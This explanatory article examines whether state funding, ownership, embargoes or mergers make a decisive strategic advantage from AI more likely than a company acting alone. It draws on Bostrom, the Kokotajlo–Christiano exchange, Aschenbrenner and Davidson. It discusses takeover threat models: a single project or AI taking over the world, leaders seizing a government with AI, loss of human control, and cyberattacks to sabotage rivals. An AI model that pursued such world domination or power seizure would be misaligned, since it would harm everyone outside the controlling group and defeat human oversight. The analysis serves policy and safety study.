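# Does state involvement make a decisive strategic advantage from AI more likely than a private company acting alone?

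## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and how a state can take part in an AI project

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else so large that its holder could take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on whether a single artificial intelligence project might get far enough ahead of the others to "dictate the future". The term has since spread to debates about national policy. Some people expect such an advantage to become more likely once a state funds, guards or owns an AI project, or merges several, because a state has money and force that no company can match. Others think a company could gain the advantage without a state, and some think state involvement would make it less likely that anyone gains it.

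### An ability, whether or not anyone uses it

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", according to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to his book. Those other advantages can include money, allies and armies. A holder could have the ability to dominate the world without ever doing so. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo stresses in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. A project could also have the advantage for years without setting up a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world that is strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination.

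If a country never tries to dominate the world, there is little evidence of whether it could have. Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether the United States could have done so just after 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One of them, Joshua Fox, thought that a country willing to bomb Soviet cities with its first few weapons, and to build more of them quickly, could have succeeded. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

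Being ahead in AI is a much weaker condition than having a decisive strategic advantage. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States also had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. This wide lead did not put the United States in a position to rule China. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since the holder may have to be safe from present and future attacks. A country with nuclear missiles can threaten destruction without being able to govern other countries.

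A very capable AI is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage either. Grace notes that copies of one system could together outdo the rest of humanity and still give nobody such an advantage if different parties control the copies. She calls that the usual outcome for a new technology.

Current debate mostly uses the term in a narrower sense. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field, will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk. Adherents of what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to progress about as fast, but expect people to lose control of it, in which case no government or company would hold the advantage for long. Adherents of the "replacement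 doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing a weapon that lets one actor defeat all the others. If they are right, a state would not get a decisive advantage from AI, whichever project it backed.

### How far ahead, and in what units

How long a lead has to last depends on how fast everything else is moving. Kokotajlo takes a "soft takeoff" to be roughly the Industrial Revolution again, but 10 to 100 times faster and with no sudden leap by a single project. At that speed, a change that once took thirty years, such as cars replacing horses on a street, would take between four months and three years. The concept is loose, but it still gives a rough picture of many projects advancing quickly together. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, the AI researcher Thomas Larsen lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among widely used ideas that he thinks are bad because they are so unclear,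 and Kokotajlo himself has come to prefer another definition.

A project can hoard its advances, keeping them to itself while still using what others publish. An AI company can do this and still sell answers from its model, as long as it keeps the model and the methods private. Grace doubts that projects will agonise over whether to sell their advances or hoard them, because she expects one option to be obviously better in the circumstances. She suggests that a lone inventor of writing, for example, should probably not have kept it secret to try to seize power.

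The recipe spreads anyway, through a process called diffusion. An assistant takes a job at a bakery across town, a customer works out the ingredients, a magazine prints a similar recipe, and a year later every bakery in the district makes the same loaf.

Hoarding and diffusion together determine the size of a lead, which can be measured in ideas or in time. In Kokotajlo's example, one project has 100 hoarded ideas and its rival has 10, so the leader is 90 ideas ahead. The lead in clock time is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position. To use invented rates, if the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years. If progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months, though the lead is still 90 ideas.

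Kokotajlo uses the analogy of two identical cars accelerating up a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. If each gains 3 metres per second of speed every second, the cars are 13.5 metres apart when the rear one sets off and 76.5 metres apart seven seconds later, yet the rear car is still three seconds behind. Metres stand for ideas and seconds for clock time. It isn't settled whether a lead in ideas or a lead in clock time matters more for power over others. When a reader suggested the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky".

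According to Grace's summary, Bostrom's list of factors that widen or narrow the gap between projects includes the speed of the takeoff, the spread of ideas, regulation, and the expropriation of winnings. Governments influence most of these factors.

### From customer to owner

The mildest way for a state to take part in an AI project is to buy the product. Segal notes that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to support its operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. As the designation showed, a government customer can make trouble for a company, but it does not ordinarily decide what the company trains next.

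A funder pays for the work itself, often before there is anything to buy. The clearest recent example is unconfirmed. In *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026), ServerNews relayed a report that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest another $3 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI company.

A state acting as a security partner guards the project. It might vet staff, defend the company's networks against foreign spies and help keep the trained model from being stolen. It would probably also learn a good deal about what the company has. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, does not amount to a security partnership.

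A state can use export controls to affect an AI project's rivals without intervening in the project itself. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, published a rule under which it approves sales of certain AI chips to China case by case and the government takes a share of the proceeds. Mint, in *Maybe I should do it*, puts the share at an estimated 15 to 20%. The rule is less restrictive than an embargo, and it gives the government a financial reason to allow sales.

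A state can organise a merger that brings separate AI projects under one direction. The closest example from 2026, though a weak one, is Cohere's agreement in April to take over Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in a deal that values the two together at about $20 billion. The Canadian and German governments backed the deal, and the German government plans to be an anchor customer, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. That is less than arranging the merger, and the large new investment, $600 million, comes from the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl. Aleph Alpha had also stopped competing to build ever-larger language models in 2024, so the deal does not remove a frontier competitor. It was still awaiting final regulatory approval in September, as ITPro reported in *No government or enterprise should have to choose*.

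State ownership can range from a few per cent of a company's shares to nationalisation. The US government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in the CBS News article *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These include roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, for up to $8.9 billion, and about 2% of another chipmaker, GlobalFoundries. The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much influence it gives the government. In US Steel, for example, the government has a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions.

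Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea of each leading AI company giving 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report that Mariella Moon (2026) relayed in July 2026 in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories in an interview that September. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that", as Alina Maria Stan (2026) recounts in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake.

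The order from customer to owner roughly reflects how much say the state gets over the project, not how large the effects are. A strict chip embargo could hold rivals back far more than a 5% shareholding would help the company at home. A state can also do several of these things at once, as the United States did in 2026.

### Who runs the frontier in December 2026

Segal names three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of AI innovation, and contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money and research drove the discoveries. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024.

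The US government does not appear to own a share of any of the three. In late November 2026, Namrata Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* still described deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as something Trump had said he might consider. Sen also gives Anthropic a Nasdaq ticker, which would make it publicly traded, not state-owned. CBS News names only a handful of the 41 holdings, and those are in chips, steel and minerals, not AI laboratories. Around the start of December, Trump was reportedly weighing a stake in Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI projects depend on.

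Ownership is a less useful test of state involvement in China. The Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms towards the government's goals, and Segal sees "little question" that the Party is in command, even where its interests and the firms' diverge. A Chinese AI company with private shareholders may therefore not be acting alone. American companies don't act entirely alone either, since their government buys from them and licenses chip sales to their Chinese competitors. The realistic comparison is therefore between more and less state involvement.

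### Three questions that need separate answers

People who argue about state involvement may be asking whether it makes the state's own project more likely to gain a decisive advantage, whether it makes anyone more likely to gain one, or who would hold such an advantage if one were gained.

A hypothetical example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose one project has a 4% chance of being first to a decisive advantage and all its rivals together have a 5% chance. A state then funds the project and cuts off its rivals' supply of chips.

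| Invented figures | Without backing | With backing |
|---|---|---|
| The backed project gains the advantage | 4% | 6% |
| Any one of its rivals does | 5% | 2% |
| Anyone does | 9% | 8% |
| The backed project's share of the total | 44% | 75% |

State backing has made the project 50% more likely to succeed, but it has also made it slightly less likely that anyone gains a decisive advantage. A minister and a critic could each cite one of these results and talk past each other. In the last row, the chance that the winner is the state's own project, if anyone does gain a decisive advantage, rises from just under one in two to three in four.

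The total rises only when the backed project gains more than its rivals lose. If the rivals' chance had fallen from 5% to 4%, the total would have risen to 10%. Their chance may not fall, because a government that sees a neighbour spend heavily on AI may do the same. Judging whether an advantage has become more likely overall therefore requires evidence about how state involvement affects rivals, as well as evidence that a state can speed up its own project.

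Knowing which project wins is not enough to know who holds the advantage. Bostrom separates the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and Grace adds that the people who run a project may not direct the AI it makes, for instance if the company sells versions to many organisations. A state that is only a customer of the winning company has a contract, which may be of little use once the company has won. A state that owns the company has a stronger claim to the advantage, provided that its officials can give the orders in practice. Grace accepts that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the atomic bomb, but thinks that any small group inside the project would have found that hard.

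## The view that a state makes a decisive advantage more likely

In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo posted an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers. It started from a forecast by the researcher Paul Christiano, who replied in the comments. They never agreed on whether a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff, but their views on states were closer. Christiano granted that a major power might pull ahead of the others, and Kokotajlo answered that a decisive advantage was "significantly more likely to happen if a nation-state gets involved" than with just a private company. Both were writing mainly about companies, so their reasons for the claim are spread throughout the discussion.

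### Thirty years then, three years or less now

Christiano forecast a soft takeoff. People often cited him as a reason to doubt that any project would gain a decisive advantage, since steady growth and constant copying would keep rivals close behind every leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the forecast but disputed the conclusion. He thought that even in a soft takeoff, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or a single AI would be able to take over the world.

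Kokotajlo's argument starts with war. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed at similar ratings for countries' fighting strength, and put the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made them obsolete in turn a decade or so later. A pilot in a dogfight against aircraft thirty years older would be limited only by ammunition. Any one of the great powers of 1910 could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

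If a thirty-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and AI makes everything 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of between 0.3 years (under four months) and three years should be enough in a soft takeoff.

Two readers disputed the history. One pointed out that the Germany of 1939 depended on imported fuel and materials that the industries of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of fuel partway across Europe. Kokotajlo admitted that this might be right and called himself "just an armchair general". The other reader said that whenever a better battleship design appeared, every country with enough shipyards switched to it and the race began again from scratch. This counts against the naval evidence, because a new type of ship also made the leader's own old fleet obsolete.

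Another objection was that the thirty-year figure comes from comparing the largest countries, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year is only about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that he had been thinking of an already large country growing fast through AI, though he believed a corporation could do it too. Someone else pointed out that having one company thirty years ahead does not put a whole country thirty years ahead. The fair comparison would be a single company sent back thirty years, and what it could do for itself or for the country where it landed.

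These objections apply more strongly to a company than to a state. A major power already has the size, the army and some of the supply lines that the historical examples depended on, while a company would have to acquire them.

One commenter imagined an AI that could only choose targets and plan strategy for a nuclear war. Many companies could build it, but only the United States, Russia and China would have the arsenals to benefit from it. If its help were equivalent to 1,000 chess rating points, the first of the three to get it would have a temporary decisive advantage, since a player with that margin wins well over 99% of the time. The commenter doubted that the country would risk a first strike. Still, the AI in the example is mediocre, and the state's existing weapons supply most of the advantage.

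### Getting ahead without out-inventing the world

Kokotajlo's hoarding model was meant to show that a project can pull ahead of everyone else without innovating faster than all of them combined, because a project that hoards can add its private discoveries to everyone's public ones. He often met the objection that this was impossible.

Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 discoveries a year. The leading project makes 12 a year and keeps them secret, and the runner-up makes 10 and does the same. After three years, the leader can use 336 discoveries, the runner-up 330 and everyone else 300. The leader made less than a tenth of the world's discoveries but can use more of them than anyone else. If having more discoveries also helps a project make new ones, the gap widens faster each year.

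The model no longer holds if the leader's secrets get out, which Kokotajlo thought could happen through leaks, spies, or sales of products that buyers can copy. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because human nature would not change and people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, but still needed four more years to make its own. England had less success in keeping its early industrial technology at home. It passed laws to do so, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officers. Kokotajlo explains the difference by arguing that a whole economy leaks much more than one project does. Both examples involve states trying to keep secrets, so they offer little evidence of how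 well a company would do so.

He thought a leading project might survive without sales for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit by 2019 and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

Kokotajlo's scenario also involves governments. The leading AI companies "go quiet", and several either receive huge investments or become state property with practically unlimited funds. The leader begins a year ahead of the next project, but spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below his thirty-year mark.

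### The price of not selling

Christiano's main objection was that a company lets other people use its technology because they pay for it, and it spends that money on developing more. A project that refuses to sell has less money, buys less compute and keeps falling further behind its ordinary competitors. Christiano added that if the project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world through the normal business of selling products.

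Wei Dai, another participant, made the related point that if AI were speeding up growth that much, at least a tenth of the world's output might be going into AI research, and not even Google could pay its share for long without short-term profits. He suggested that a company could earn these profits by selling AI services without handing over anything a customer could copy. Kokotajlo liked this suggestion but also came to see the force of the objection, because in an economy growing so quickly, the investors who could afford to fund a leading project one year might be "paupers" beside those funding its rivals the next.

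Kokotajlo then asked whether one project wouldn't have more compute than the others and pull ahead for as long as its funds lasted. He meant more than any single rival, but Christiano took him to mean more than all the others together. Christiano replied that such a project would account for a large part of the world's spending and would be a "coalition of states" rather than a project. The misunderstanding led him to concede that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo quoted the remark in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and wrote that it had surprised him.

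The concession is consistent with Christiano's objection. He argues that a company that hoards its AI fails because it gives up the income that its competitors reinvest. A state can hoard AI and still have an income, since it can tax the companies that sell theirs.

Christiano's concession is limited, though. He said only that a major power could pull ahead, not that a company becomes more likely to gain a decisive advantage once a government funds or owns it. A great power whose private companies led the world in AI might win a war easily without running any of them. States look promising in this exchange partly because of their size, which does not depend on whether they take part in an AI project.

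### Embargo and annexation

The other powers that set a state apart from a company came up because Kokotajlo was explaining why nobody could stop the leading project. The obvious way to stop it is for the trailing projects to join forces. Kokotajlo thought they would find it hard to share AI research, because he believed AI progress came mostly from rare, clever people talking face to face, and much less from the separate actions of millions of people, as in trade. Christiano did not see why a coalition would need to be special, and expected it to look much like the existing world economy.

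Kokotajlo answered that the leader would keep using everything the coalition made. To hold the leader back, the coalition would have to deny it those innovations, which would take something close to an enforced, worldwide embargo. Anyone with that much political power could do more than refuse to trade, he argued: "Why not just annex them or shut them down?"

Christiano asked why the leader could spy on its rivals if they could not spy on it. Kokotajlo replied that one corporation can, with difficulty, keep secrets from the rest of the economy, but that a large part of the world contains too many people who might leak or sell what they know. A coalition without the power to impose an embargo would have to limit its secrets, and therefore its control, to a few chief executives and boards.

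So embargo and annexation were first raised as ways to block a decisive advantage, and a government could use them this way against a company. Kokotajlo made this point when he rejected Christiano's idea that a company with good enough products could take over the world by selling them. He thought the company would eventually attract too much attention and "get nationalized or taxed or copied".

A government that shuts down an AI company removes a contender, but one that annexes the company acquires its models, staff and secrets, and may go on to gain a decisive advantage itself. Annexation may make such an advantage more likely overall by preserving a lead that the company would have lost by running out of money or having its secrets stolen by spies. If the company was going to succeed anyway, annexation changes only who holds the advantage. An embargo on foreign rivals can likewise either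 stop a foreign developer that is ahead or protect a domestic developer's lead.

Another remark in the exchange counts against the view. Kokotajlo expected some projects to ally and form two or three coalitions "of almost equal strength". If states led those coalitions, the world might resemble that of 1910, when each great power would have been able to conquer most of the globe if the others had not prevented it.

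### The flaw that Kokotajlo found

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time, and none of the essay's critics had noticed.

When everyone speeds up tenfold, the lead a project needs for a decisive advantage falls from thirty years to three. But an existing three-year lead also shrinks to 0.3 years, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. According to the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching one from three years to thirty in the twentieth century.

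Hoarding ideas helps the leader only a little if most of its progress comes from other people. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public sources, which its rivals can also use.

In the earlier invented case, a leader is 90 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 30 a year. If everything speeds up tenfold again, both projects pick up 270 public ideas a year, and the leader finds 33 more by itself while the rival finds 30. After three years the leader is 99 ideas ahead, slightly more than before, but the rival now gains 300 ideas a year and could close the gap in four months. To be three years ahead at the new pace, the leader would need a gap of 900 ideas. To build that gap in three years, it would have to find 300 ideas a year by itself, ten times as many as its rival.

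Kokotajlo concluded that his old argument, once corrected, supported nearly the opposite of his original claim. The more evenly a takeoff spreads across projects, the more this automatic shrinking of the lead reduces the chance of a decisive advantage. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage if anyone could keep it. He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaking would probably not speed up as much as the technology.

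The remaining case depends on progress being concentrated during the takeoff. Kokotajlo thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30%, but here is a rough one. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, one project makes and hoards 30 of them, and everyone else publishes. After three years the project has all 300 and its rivals have 210. At 70 a year, the rivals need about fifteen months to catch up. If the pace instead doubles each year, from 100 to 200 to 400, the project has 700 discoveries and its rivals have 490. The rivals would gain 560 in the fourth year, so they are four and a half months behind, just above Kokotajlo's minimum lead of 0.3 years. At the same doubling pace, a project doing 10% of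 the research would be only about five weeks ahead.

On these figures, a project's share of world research matters a great deal, and a state may be able to change that share quickly. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but it is split among competing companies. A government that merged those companies could create a project well above the 30% mark, if compute is a fair guide to research. A company would struggle to do the same by buying its competitors, if only because governments can block mergers.

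Kokotajlo also left open the possibility that a company could gain a decisive advantage. He imagined one gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

### What a state can change in the model

In Kokotajlo's model, a project's lead in clock time is its lead in ideas divided by the number of ideas its nearest rival gains in a year. A state's powers can be sorted by their effect on this model, though Kokotajlo did not do so. Funding raises the number of discoveries the leader makes. Secrecy and embargoes reduce the number of ideas that reach the rival. Annexation adds another project's discoveries to the leader's and removes a competitor.

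The figures in the table are again invented. The leader starts 90 ideas ahead of the runner-up. Each year both pick up 240 public ideas, the leader finds 60 of its own, and the runner-up finds 30. Half of the leader's discoveries leak to its rivals, which gives the runner-up another 30. Both therefore gain 300 ideas a year, and without state help the gap stays at 90.

| What the state does | What changes | Lead in ideas after a year | Lead in clock time |
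|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 90 | 3.6 months |
| Funds the leader | Leader finds 120 ideas a year, half of which leak | 120 | 4.4 months |
| Stops the leaks | Runner-up loses 30 ideas a year | 120 | 5.3 months |
| Imposes an embargo | Runner-up can use only half of the public ideas | 210 | 14 months |
| Annexes the runner-up | Leader gains 30 ideas a year; the next rival is 150 behind and finds 15 | 180 | 7.2 months |

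In this example, funding adds the least to the leader's lead in time, because half of the extra discoveries leak and help the runner-up catch up faster. Stopping the leaks widens the gap in ideas by the same amount but gives a longer lead in time, because it also slows the runner-up. The embargo looks powerful because the example assumes it is extremely effective. A government can't stop a foreign laboratory from reading published papers, but it can deny the laboratory chips or access to models, which may leave it with ideas that it lacks the means to use.

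The table also assumes that the runner-up's government does nothing. Suppose it pays for 60 extra discoveries a year, and these do not leak. The funded leader then ends the year only 60 discoveries ahead, and the runner-up could close the gap in less than two months. The leader would have been better off if neither state had paid for anything.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo listed ways a leading company can lengthen its lead, such as lobbying for regulations that keep competitors out, or using its reputation to attract talent and investment. A government can impose such regulations itself. He warned that such forces would need to be "very strong indeed" to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead. State powers are among the few that might be that strong, especially in combination. A merged, well-funded and well-guarded project whose foreign rivals are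 short of chips would have several of the terms moving in its favour at once.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, predicted in 2024 that the United States would build more or less that project. His essay series *Situational Awareness* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of human experts in most fields. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

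He thought the government might work with the AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the laboratories and the big cloud computing firms, rather than nationalise them. He also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it had been with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research on nuclear chain reactions, after months of waiting, and the United States did not launch a full bomb programme until December 1941.

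Aschenbrenner gave several reasons for a government project, and the risk of theft bears most on a decisive advantage. He thought that the better methods of Western laboratories might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that Chinese spies could easily take those methods along with the trained models. In his view, a private company probably could not protect itself at all against a full effort by Chinese intelligence. It would need guards for its data centres and the intelligence agencies to vet and monitor its staff. In terms of the hoarding model, he was saying that private projects leak nearly everything, so only a state can make hoarding work.

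Aschenbrenner thought a short lead might be enough. In Situational Awareness, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological lead of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at twenty to thirty years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI developed explosively, a lead of only months might be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

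The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological gap of that size can decide a battle between conventional armies, but much weaker evidence about world domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition fought over Kuwait and did not try to govern Iraq.

Aschenbrenner's account also gives less support than it first seems to the claim that a state makes a decisive advantage more likely overall. He found it plausible that, if companies built superintelligence alone, a single chief executive could overthrow the US government, or China could steal the technology and race ahead with fewer precautions. His government project is meant to prevent both. It makes an American advantage more likely and a Chinese or corporate one less likely, and he does not estimate the net effect. He also expected the Chinese government to make an all-out effort of its own once it took AGI seriously, which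 could cancel the effect of American funding.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true. In December 2026, some of it looks distant. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are still separate companies, their September accord with the White House is voluntary, and non-defence federal spending on AI research is far below trillions. Aschenbrenner had allowed for a looser arrangement than nationalisation, so Trump's refusal to nationalise the laboratories does not contradict him. Trump's talk of taking shares in them is a small step in the direction he expected. He had also predicted that the mood in Washington would change around 2026 or 2027, before any project started, so the fact that the companies have not yet merged counts only slightly against him.

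### Kokotajlo's later views

Kokotajlo has since heard that private companies may be worse at keeping secrets than he assumed in 2019. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview about a scenario he helped write, he says that security experts at major AI companies told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the companies and could take whatever it really wanted. This is second-hand, and security staff have reasons to be pessimistic. But if they are right, a company can protect what it hoards only as long as China doesn't really want it, and a state's help would be very valuable to any project trying to keep a lead.

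In 2025 Kokotajlo returned to the subject of states when he commented on an article by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores whether a country that led in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output. Kokotajlo wrote that even a small nation could "easily" outgrow the rest of the world, on two conditions. First, it would need a sizeable head start in the period when AI rapidly improves itself. He thought a lead of years would certainly be enough and a lead of months might be. Second, the rest of the world would have to refrain from attacking it or imposing a very strong embargo or blockade. He wasn't sure that even a blockade would work, because that depended on how much industry and raw material the country needed to start a robot economy.

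His reason was a sharper version of his 2019 argument about leaks. People copy technology at human speed. If China were progressing at 100 times the normal rate, American engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because once AI systems did all of the sensitive research, no human employee would know the secrets and a foreign government would have nobody to recruit.

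Davidson objected that engineers in other countries would have AI too. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying about as much, because a copier begins with extra clues. Kokotajlo agreed, provided the copiers had equally good AI, but he was picturing one country getting superintelligence months or years before the others. They disagreed mainly about how long such a lead could last. Davidson expected other countries to have powerful AI, whether they built it or bought it from competing American companies. But he accepted that if progress became explosive, a country six months behind might not copy fast enough to catch up.

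Kokotajlo used Israel as his example of a small nation, imagining that it had 5% of the world's compute and a six-month lead over the United States, which had more than ten times as much compute. He conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly with so much compute, but assumed for the sake of argument that it would still need six months. In that time, he argued, Israel could sell software and services to the whole world, spend the income on minerals and factories, and have advanced robots and weapons while the United States was still converting its first production lines. If technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would be like a fifty-year lead in military technology.

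Davidson asked whether this assumed a merger of the company and the government. Kokotajlo said he had been imagining close cooperation between them but did not think it was necessary, because a company might outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. He still thinks states have better odds in one respect, because his conditions include not being attacked or blockaded, and a government with an army can act against both.

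Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and that it just assumes the government will do what he and his co-authors advise.

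## The view that a company could get there without a state

Tom Davidson describes two ways a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a government's help. It could grow until it outproduced everyone else put together, or its leaders could use their AI to seize a government that already has an army. He thinks the first is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". He is worried enough about the second that he has co-written a long report on how to prevent it.

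### From a monopoly on AI to most of the world's factories

Davidson makes his economic argument in an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In his scenario, a company automates its own research before anyone else does, and its methods improve quickly for a while. It then extends its short lead by buying most of the world's AI compute. It can outbid its rivals because its demonstrations attract more investment, or because it earns more from each chip with its better methods. It might also lobby for rules that hold competitors back, or sabotage their work with cyberattacks.

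A monopoly is easier to imagine in AI than in most industries. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific questions, by April 2025. Frontier models are expensive to develop but cheap to serve to each additional customer, which favours the biggest seller. But three companies have held the top spot, and Davidson's argument depends on a single company staying ahead for months or years.

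That company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, counting quality as well as quantity, but it would own few factories. In Davidson's second step, it acquires more than half of the world's physical capital. He chose half because he expects larger economies to grow faster after AGI, so an owner of more than half could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. He estimates the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company could not buy that much even if it spent $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

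Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires its first $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of the nine months.

He would bet against this, because he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the EA Forum, also gives a doubling time of about a year for robots made with current physical technology and plenty of AI labour, and adds that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast interview, reports a similar estimate, based on tables of what each industry buys from the others and assuming that labour is free.

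The robot industry is growing more slowly than that today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time for production at about three years. The current supply of precision gearboxes would allow roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times present output. If output doubled every month, it would hit that limit in five months unless the company could also make far more gearboxes.

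In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the forum version of the essay, a reader asked why Davidson's calculation started at AGI. Davidson agreed that it should start later, at the end of the burst of progress in which the company's AI rapidly improves its own software, because rivals could not have roughly equal AI until then. By that point the company would have better AI for designing robots and would have had longer to test them. He added a correction to the appendix saying that a company was more likely to outgrow the world than he had thought.

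The reader also noticed that the capital need not double every month from the start. It could begin by doubling every 2.4 months, as long as the pace doubled with every three doublings. Davidson's revised scenario has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots whose number doubles in about a month at first and then faster. The table below shows these cases, with the rest of the world fixed at $400 trillion. The last row uses the reader's rule for acceleration.

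| Starting capital | Doubling time | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 month | 9 months | $512 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 1 year | 9 months | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 1 month | 6 months | $16 trillion |
| $250 billion | 1 month at first, then accelerating | 6 months | Passes $400 trillion after about 4 months |

In the last case, growth would become infinite less than two weeks after passing $400 trillion, so something would have to slow it down. The case is still useful for comparing companies with states, because the size of the first investment matters little in it. Quadrupling that investment would save two months if capital kept doubling monthly, but only about a week if the doubling accelerated like this. So a state's larger budget would help much less than faster robots would.

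Even after the correction, Davidson said he would "still bet against the lab". One reason is that the lab would need cooperation from businesses with skills it lacks. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any improved machine, or wait six months and deal with the second-place lab instead.

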